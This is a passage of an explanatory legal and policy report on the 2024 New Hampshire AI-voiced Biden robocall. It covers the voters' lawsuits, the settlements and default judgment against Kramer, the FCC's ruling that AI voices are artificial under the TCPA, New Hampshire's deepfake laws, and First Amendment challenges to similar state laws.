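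The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that works on free speech and elections, filed a brief on the other side. It pointed out that the complaint identified no recipient who felt threatened. All three voters who sued had recognized the call as fake. The foundation warned that applying section 11(b) here would turn a ban on true threats into a federal ban on misleading political speech. The League replied that the law regulates conduct and that, even if it did restrict speech, it would do so narrowly enough to be constitutional.

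On 26 March 2025, Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss the voters' claims against Life and Voice Broadcasting. He held that the calls could count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce. Free Speech For People (2025), a legal group representing the plaintiffs, quotes his view that the message was "designed to make voters fearful of voting in the primary", because it suggested that a primary vote could weaken or cancel their vote in November.

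All three voters still voted after receiving the call. Government Technology's *New Hampshire Judge Denies Dismissal of Biden Robocall Case* reports that James Fieseher, of Dover, listened for 15 to 20 seconds before realizing the call was not legitimate. Nancy Marashio, of New London, thought the voice sounded like Biden but that the message made no sense. McAuliffe wrote that the defendants were not protected just because the attempt to suppress the voters' votes was "clumsy and unsuccessful."

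McAuliffe was right that a failed attempt is still an attempt. It is harder to say whether the robocall was an attempt at intimidation. His answer depends on voters' fear of losing a vote, a loss the script only implied, and a later court could reasonably call the message deceptive but not intimidating. He was also deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

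He had less trouble with the TCPA claim. The companies argued that they had not "initiated" the calls and that the law allows political calls to landlines without consent. National Law Review's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025) explains why both arguments failed. A company can be liable for a call it did not physically place if it was involved enough, and Voice Broadcasting had allegedly suggested the line telling people to call Sullivan to get off the list. The exemption for political calls requires a working way to opt out, and giving people Sullivan's cell phone number did not meet that requirement.

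The next day McAuliffe refused to ban the defendants from making similar calls while the case continued. In his *Order* for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, he found that the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without a ban, and that their request was too vague. He also wrote that whether the two League organizations had the right to sue was a "close and difficult call". The organizations argued that the robocall had forced them to divert staff and money to correcting it.

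### The phone companies settle

Lingo left the case on the day of McAuliffe's first ruling. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) permanently ended all claims against Lingo, with neither side paying costs or fees. The other terms are confidential.

Life and Voice Broadcasting settled publicly. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), which McAuliffe approved on 23 May, they acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters" in violation of section 11(b). The document requires no damages, but it does set rules for their business:

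- Clients must sign an attestation for each caller ID number they use, and software must check that the number matches the client.
- An employee must listen to each recording and check the caller ID before approving a calling campaign.
- If that review finds spoofed numbers or intimidating calls, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client's future business and alert the authorities.

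The attestations improve on the blanket form that Lingo had accepted from Life, but a dishonest client can still sign one. Having someone listen to the recording is probably the better safeguard, because an employee who heard the president telling Democrats to skip a primary would have had good reason to ask questions. The court can punish the companies for contempt if they break the terms.

### Judgment without a defense

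Kramer was the only defendant left. The plaintiffs had served him with the complaint despite what the court called his "apparent efforts to avoid service", but he did not answer it. The court recorded his default on 29 August 2024. He also missed a hearing on 9 September 2025.

On 17 October 2025, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended a default judgment against Kramer on all four claims (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). By defaulting, Kramer had conceded the plaintiffs' factual allegations, so she only had to decide whether the alleged conduct broke the law and what relief to recommend.

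She noted that the acquittal did not block the lawsuit. The civil claims arose under different statutes and required proof only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they were more likely true than not. The voters won without anyone weighing the evidence against Kramer's account, even by this lower standard, because he did not offer one.

Each voter's damages started at $2,500, made up of $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. All three laws allow a court to triple the amount for a willful or knowing violation. Saint-Marc relied on the FCC's findings to conclude that Kramer's violation met that standard. Fieseher, Marashio and Patricia Gingrich were therefore awarded $7,500 each, or $22,500 in total, plus interest from the date of judgment.

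During the case, a New Hampshire Union Leader article put the possible damages at $37.5 million to $187.5 million, multiplying $7,500 by the estimated 5,000 to 25,000 calls. But only three recipients had sued, so only three received damages.

### What the injunction forbids

The plaintiffs had also asked for an order telling Kramer not to violate the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA or the state election laws. Saint-Marc rejected this as an "obey the law" injunction, too general to tell a person exactly what is off limits. She wrote a narrower one that permanently bars Kramer, anywhere in the United States, from:

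- organizing deceptive and coercive robocalls that intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, or attempt to
- using an automated dialing system for election calls in which a convincingly altered recording misrepresents what someone said, without that person's consent
- causing election calls to display false caller ID
- sending prerecorded political messages that do not say within 30 seconds whom they are for and who paid
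- knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a political call.

She made the ban nationwide because the national League was a plaintiff and needed protection outside New Hampshire too. The order does not bar Kramer from political work or from using a cloned voice with the person's permission.

The ban on altered recordings may not cover calls like Kramer's, which went to a prepared list of voters. It relies on the TCPA's definition of an automated dialing system, which the Supreme Court limited in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. The bans on false caller ID and on misrepresenting a call's origin would still cover such calls.

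Kramer did not object within the 14 days allowed. *Order* (McAuliffe, 2025) approved the recommendation on 20 November for the reasons Saint-Marc had given. Kramer also lost his right to appeal by not objecting.

### Is it a precedent?

The League of Women Voters exaggerated when it called the result a "critical precedent against the weaponization of artificial intelligence in elections". A federal district court's decision does not bind other judges, and they have little reason to follow one in which the defendant conceded the facts by not appearing in court.

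The judgment also left open whether private parties can sue under section 11(b). The Voting Rights Act expressly lets the US attorney general enforce the section but does not mention lawsuits by voters. Under *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private parties can sue only if Congress intended to create both a private right and a private remedy.

The Justice Department argued that section 11(b) meets this test because it protects "any person" who votes or tries to. It added that the Supreme Court has let private parties enforce other parts of the Act that do not expressly allow them to. The Coolidge Reagan Foundation answered that section 11(b) is written to restrain wrongdoers, not to grant rights to voters. It also noted that another part of the Act lists the sections that secure "rights" and includes 11(a) but not 11(b).

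Saint-Marc cited recent decisions on both sides of the question and assumed, "without deciding", that the plaintiffs could sue. Lingo had raised the issue but settled before McAuliffe ruled on its motion. The assumption did not affect the amount awarded, which was based entirely on the TCPA and state law.

McAuliffe's March 2025 ruling is probably more useful to future plaintiffs than the final judgment, because two companies with lawyers had contested the issue and he explained why a deceptive robocall could count as attempted intimidation. But the ruling is one trial judge's view at an early stage of a case.

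### Kramer refuses to pay

Kramer called the lawsuit a publicity stunt and said on 25 November 2025 that he would not pay the voters. The Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* quotes his email: "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts." The dates do not support this explanation, because the court had recorded his default more than nine months before the acquittal.

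He has also refused to pay the FCC's $6 million fine, but the voters are better placed to collect than the FCC because they already have a court judgment and do not need to win a trial first. Courtney Hostetler of Free Speech For People said the plaintiffs would explore further action if he did not pay. No payment or attempt to collect appears to have been reported since.

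## Rules on AI voices and election deepfakes since February 2024

On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the robocall, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the TCPA. That summer New Hampshire passed two laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of real people. Lawmakers and regulators had started work on all three measures before Kramer's calls, and probably neither state law would have covered them.

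### Why a cloned voice is "artificial"

The TCPA does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) reasons that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. It cites *Trim v. Reward Zone USA*, a 2023 appeals court decision that described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". The description was an aside, since the case was about text messages, but it is a natural reading of "artificial".

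The FCC also rejected a possible argument that the TCPA doesn't cover software able to hold a conversation because it is equivalent to a live agent. In 2020, the FCC had applied the law to calls in which a live agent chooses which recorded clips to play. It took the same approach to AI voices, whether invented or copied from a real person.

Anyone calling with an AI voice therefore needs the recipient's prior consent, except in an emergency or under an exemption. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call. Telemarketers need written consent and must offer a way to opt out. State attorneys general can sue callers who break these rules, and so can recipients, as the three New Hampshire voters did.

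AI voices remain legal in robocalls under the same restrictions as other artificial or recorded voices, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) and JD Supra both pointed out. The FCC (2024) overstated its ruling when it headlined its press release "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal". A campaign can still play a cloned voice to people who have agreed to receive such calls. It may not need consent to call home landlines if it meets the conditions of the exemption for political calls.

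The ruling also made little difference to calls like Kramer's. His message was a recording, and the TCPA had covered recordings since 1991, so he would have needed the same consent if he had hired a human impressionist. The ruling matters more for AI that generates speech during the call, because those calls may not use a recording.

### What the ruling is worth in court

In June 2025 the Supreme Court reduced the legal weight of all the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA. Federal trial judges in much of the country had treated them as binding. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025) lists seven federal appeals circuits that required them to do so, not including New Hampshire's.

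In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that trial judges must interpret the law for themselves, while giving the FCC's view "appropriate respect" (quoted in National Law Review, *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders*, 2025). A company sued over AI calls can now argue that the FCC misread the statute, although nobody who commented during the FCC's inquiry opposed its conclusion.

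That argument would probably fail for a cloned voice reading a script, because "artificial" describes such a voice well. It might be more likely to succeed for software that makes a live speaker sound like someone else. A person is speaking on such a call, so the FCC's main reason for calling the voice artificial does not clearly apply. The voters' case against Kramer did not test the ruling, because his message was also prerecorded and he never contested the claim.

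### Proposals to make callers and advertisers disclose AI

In August 2024 the FCC proposed further rules in a document with the same title as the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). When asking people for consent, callers would have to tell them that it might cover AI-generated calls. Callers would also have to disclose the AI voice at the start of each call. People with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls would be exempt.

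The FCC defined an AI-generated call broadly enough to include almost any computer-generated speech or text, and asked whether that definition covered too much. It also asked whether a special tone or icon might work better than a spoken warning. A disclosure rule would help people deal with callers who follow the law, but it would have done less about Kramer, who was already hiding who was responsible for his message.

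A separate FCC proposal covered political advertisements on television and radio. Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* explains that the proposal would require those who already have to file information about such advertisements to disclose the use of AI. Brendan Carr, who opposed it as a commissioner, became the FCC's chairman in January 2025. Neither proposal appears to have become a rule.

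In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, decided not to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertisements. The FEC instead issued an interpretation stating that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a person uses. Apart from fundraising fraud, that ban covers only candidates and people working for them who falsely claim to speak for another candidate or party. Kramer had worked for Phillips, but there is no evidence that he made the robocall for the campaign, so the interpretation would probably not have applied to him.

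*FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, welcomed the February ruling but warned that it was not enough to protect elections. The warning was right, because the TCPA governs calls and texts and does not cover a fake recording of a candidate that spreads online.

### A request to drop the consent requirement

In 2026 the FCC considered a request for a waiver that would let political callers play recorded or artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, to cell phones without prior consent. Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, made the request on 31 August. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) notes that the group proposed limits on the number of calls and a way to opt out.

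ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that Club for Growth called the current rules outdated and argued that they restrict free speech. The group said loosening them would help political groups reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said a waiver could weaken a major deterrent, although some state and federal laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply.

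Kramer's calls would still have been illegal under such a waiver, because he spoofed the caller ID. But people who received a deceptive call on a cell phone would lose their simplest claim. A TCPA plaintiff can win by showing that the caller played a recording without consent, and doesn't have to prove that the message was false or that the caller meant to deceive.

The public comment period closed on 19 October. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, and no decision appears to have been reported since.

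### New Hampshire's two deepfake laws

New Hampshire regulates political deepfakes mainly by requiring disclosure, and has separately made it a felony to use a deepfake to harm the person imitated. House Bill 1596, the New Hampshire General Court's *Requiring a disclosure of deceptive artificial intelligence usage in political advertising* (2024), sets out the disclosure rules. House Bill 1432 created the felony, which appears in the New Hampshire Revised Statutes as *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* (2024).

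| | House Bill 1596 | House Bill 1432 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 1 August 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| Forbidden conduct | Distributing an AI-made message that one knows, or should know, is a deepfake of a candidate, election official or party "on the state or local ballot" | Knowingly making, distributing or presenting a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort them, or otherwise harm their finances or reputation |
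| Time window | 90 days before an election | None |
| Effect of a disclaimer | Makes the message lawful | No general exception |
| Criminal penalty | Misdemeanor for an individual, felony for an organization | Class B felony |
| Who can sue | The candidate or official depicted | The person depicted |

Under House Bill 1596, the disclaimer must state that the material "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence technology" and depicts something that did not happen. In an audio message, the disclaimer must be spoken clearly at the beginning, at the end, and at least every two minutes in between.

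Both laws exempt satire and parody, impersonations done without AI, and online services carrying other people's content. News organizations can broadcast a deepfake in a report about it if they acknowledge the doubts about its authenticity. They can also run a paid election message containing one if they leave any disclaimer in place. Akin Gump's *New Hampshire Imposes New Regulations on AI and Criminalizes Deepfakes* (2024) describes an unusual extra penalty in House Bill 1432, which bars lobbyists who have used deepfakes fraudulently from registering.

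### Would they have covered Kramer's calls?

Neither law applied in January 2024, but they might cover the same calls today. Kramer's calls went out two days before an election, within the 90-day window, and had no disclaimer. House Bill 1596 also applies to presidential primaries, under the general provisions in the New Hampshire General Court's *Political Expenditures and Contributions*.

The law that legislators finished six months after the robocall may not protect Biden, whose voice Kramer faked, because of the phrase "on the state or local ballot". Biden probably counts as a candidate under the state's definition, which includes people who raise or spend money to win an election, but he was not on New Hampshire's primary ballot. If "on the ballot" applies to candidates as well as parties, the law would not cover a deepfake of him in that primary. A prosecutor could argue that the phrase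 applies only to parties, but courts usually read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor.

The felony in House Bill 1432 does not depend on a ballot, but a prosecutor would have to prove that Kramer's purpose was to harm or embarrass Biden. The evidence suggests his purpose was more to deceive voters and attract attention. As introduced, the bill would also have enforced a ban on the fraudulent use of AI in elections, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to prohibiting certain uses of artificial intelligence* (2024). That ban would have been closer to what Kramer did than the enacted felony, which concerns harm to the person imitated.

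Under both laws, the definition of a deepfake refers to media in which a person's voice "has been digitally altered". Carpenter's software generated new speech from text, so a defendant could argue that the definition does not cover such audio. House Bill 1596 has a broader definition of "synthetic media" that includes newly created audio, but the ban itself does not use that term. A court might well treat generated speech as altered anyway, since the legislature clearly meant to cover AI.

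The state law against misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call, which the voters used in their lawsuit, fits the robocall much better. It has been in force since 2010 and carries a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. If each of the 9,581 calls counted as a separate violation, the total would be about $47.9 million. The law applies whether or not Biden was a candidate and regardless of how Kramer produced the voice. The criminal charges that the jury rejected came under other laws.

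New Hampshire's House voted 201 to 169 in 2025 to kill another bill on deepfakes of candidates, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *preventing the dissemination of deepfake materials of political candidates before an election* (2025).

### Other states and the First Amendment

Before the robocall, five states (California, Texas, Minnesota, Michigan and Washington) had laws on election deepfakes. By late 2025, about 28 did. Most, like New Hampshire, allow a political deepfake if it carries a disclaimer. Texas and Minnesota ban certain deepfakes shortly before an election if the person responsible intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The Texas law, from 2019, covers only video, so it would not have applied to a phone call.

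Opponents say these laws let the government punish political speech for being false. The First Amendment protects many false statements, and a ban on deceptive political content can also catch jokes and exaggeration. Christopher Kohls, who used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris in a parody campaign advertisement, made this argument against laws in California and Minnesota.

California's 2024 law banned materially deceptive content about candidates and elections for 120 days before an election and required a label on parody. The state argued that the law protected elections from realistic fakes and that satirists could still publish if they labeled their work. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law. He thought critics could answer deceptive speech with more speech, and that the required label was so large it would have filled the screen in plaintiff Christopher Kohls's video.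 He left in place a requirement to disclose manipulation in audio-only messages. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

Minnesota replied that its ban did not cover Kohls's videos, because no reasonable viewer would mistake them for the real Harris. Judge Laura Provinzino agreed in January 2025 that this left Kohls without grounds to sue. She also refused to block the law for a state legislator who had joined the case, because the legislator had waited too long to ask. She did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. X, the social media company, filed its own challenge in April 2025.

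New Hampshire's law is easier to defend than California's because it exempts satire completely. But its rule on labels is similar to California's, and requires them to be at least as large as the biggest text in an image or video. Its requirement of a spoken disclaimer for audio is probably easier to defend, because Mendez let a similar one stand.

A narrower law against lying about how voting works would be safer still. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Kramer's suggestion that voters had to "save" their vote comes close to that kind of lie. Such a law would apply equally to recordings of human voices.

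### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order seeking to limit state regulation of AI. Roy (2025) reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* that the FCC would then consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

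An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding state election deepfake laws. Carr's plan might not affect those state laws much, because a disclosure standard for AI models would mainly concern the companies that build the models, while New Hampshire's law applies to people who distribute a deceptive message. It is unclear whether the FCC has the authority to override either kind of state law.

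### Did Kramer's calls bring about regulation?

The dates make it hard to credit Kramer with the main rules, though he did get attention. He has boasted that $500 bought him about $5 million worth of media attention and regulatory action.

| Measure | Began | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Inquiry released 16 November 2023 | Ruling released 8 February 2024 |
| House Bill 1432 | First action 6 December 2023 | Governor signed 19 July 2024 |
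| House Bill 1596 | Introduced 15 December 2023 | Approved 2 August 2024 |

The FCC would quite likely have reached the same conclusion without the robocall, though the robocall may have made it act sooner. In its November 2023 inquiry, the FCC wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall under the TCPA. On 16 January 2024, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. The ruling cites a news report about the robocall as an example of harm, alongside scams in which callers imitate a relative in trouble, and Commissioner Starks discussed the robocall in his statement.

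BillSponsor's *New Hampshire House Bill 1432* (2024) and LegiPlex's *New Hampshire House Bill HB1596* (2024) give the start dates of the New Hampshire bills. Kramer's calls gave legislators a vivid local example while they were debating the bills, which may have helped the bills pass. Angela Brennan, the Democrat who introduced House Bill 1596, described a more general aim of deterring misinformation in the coming election without stifling innovation, according to Richardson's *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads* (2024).

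The robocall's influence on other states is harder to judge. Many more states passed laws on election deepfakes after it, but 2024 was also a presidential election year, and voice and image generators were becoming cheap and widely known. In Congress, Starks pointed to one bill that would ban AI content falsely depicting federal candidates and another that would double penalties for fraudulent AI impersonation in robocalls. Neither appears to have become law.

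The calls led directly to new obligations for only one provider, Lingo. In April 2026 Carr, who had warned against rulemaking through enforcement in the Lingo case, backed a proposal for general rules on how originating providers check their customers. Based on the agency's investigations over the previous year, Carr (2026) wrote in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that some of these providers "are not doing enough to vet their customers".
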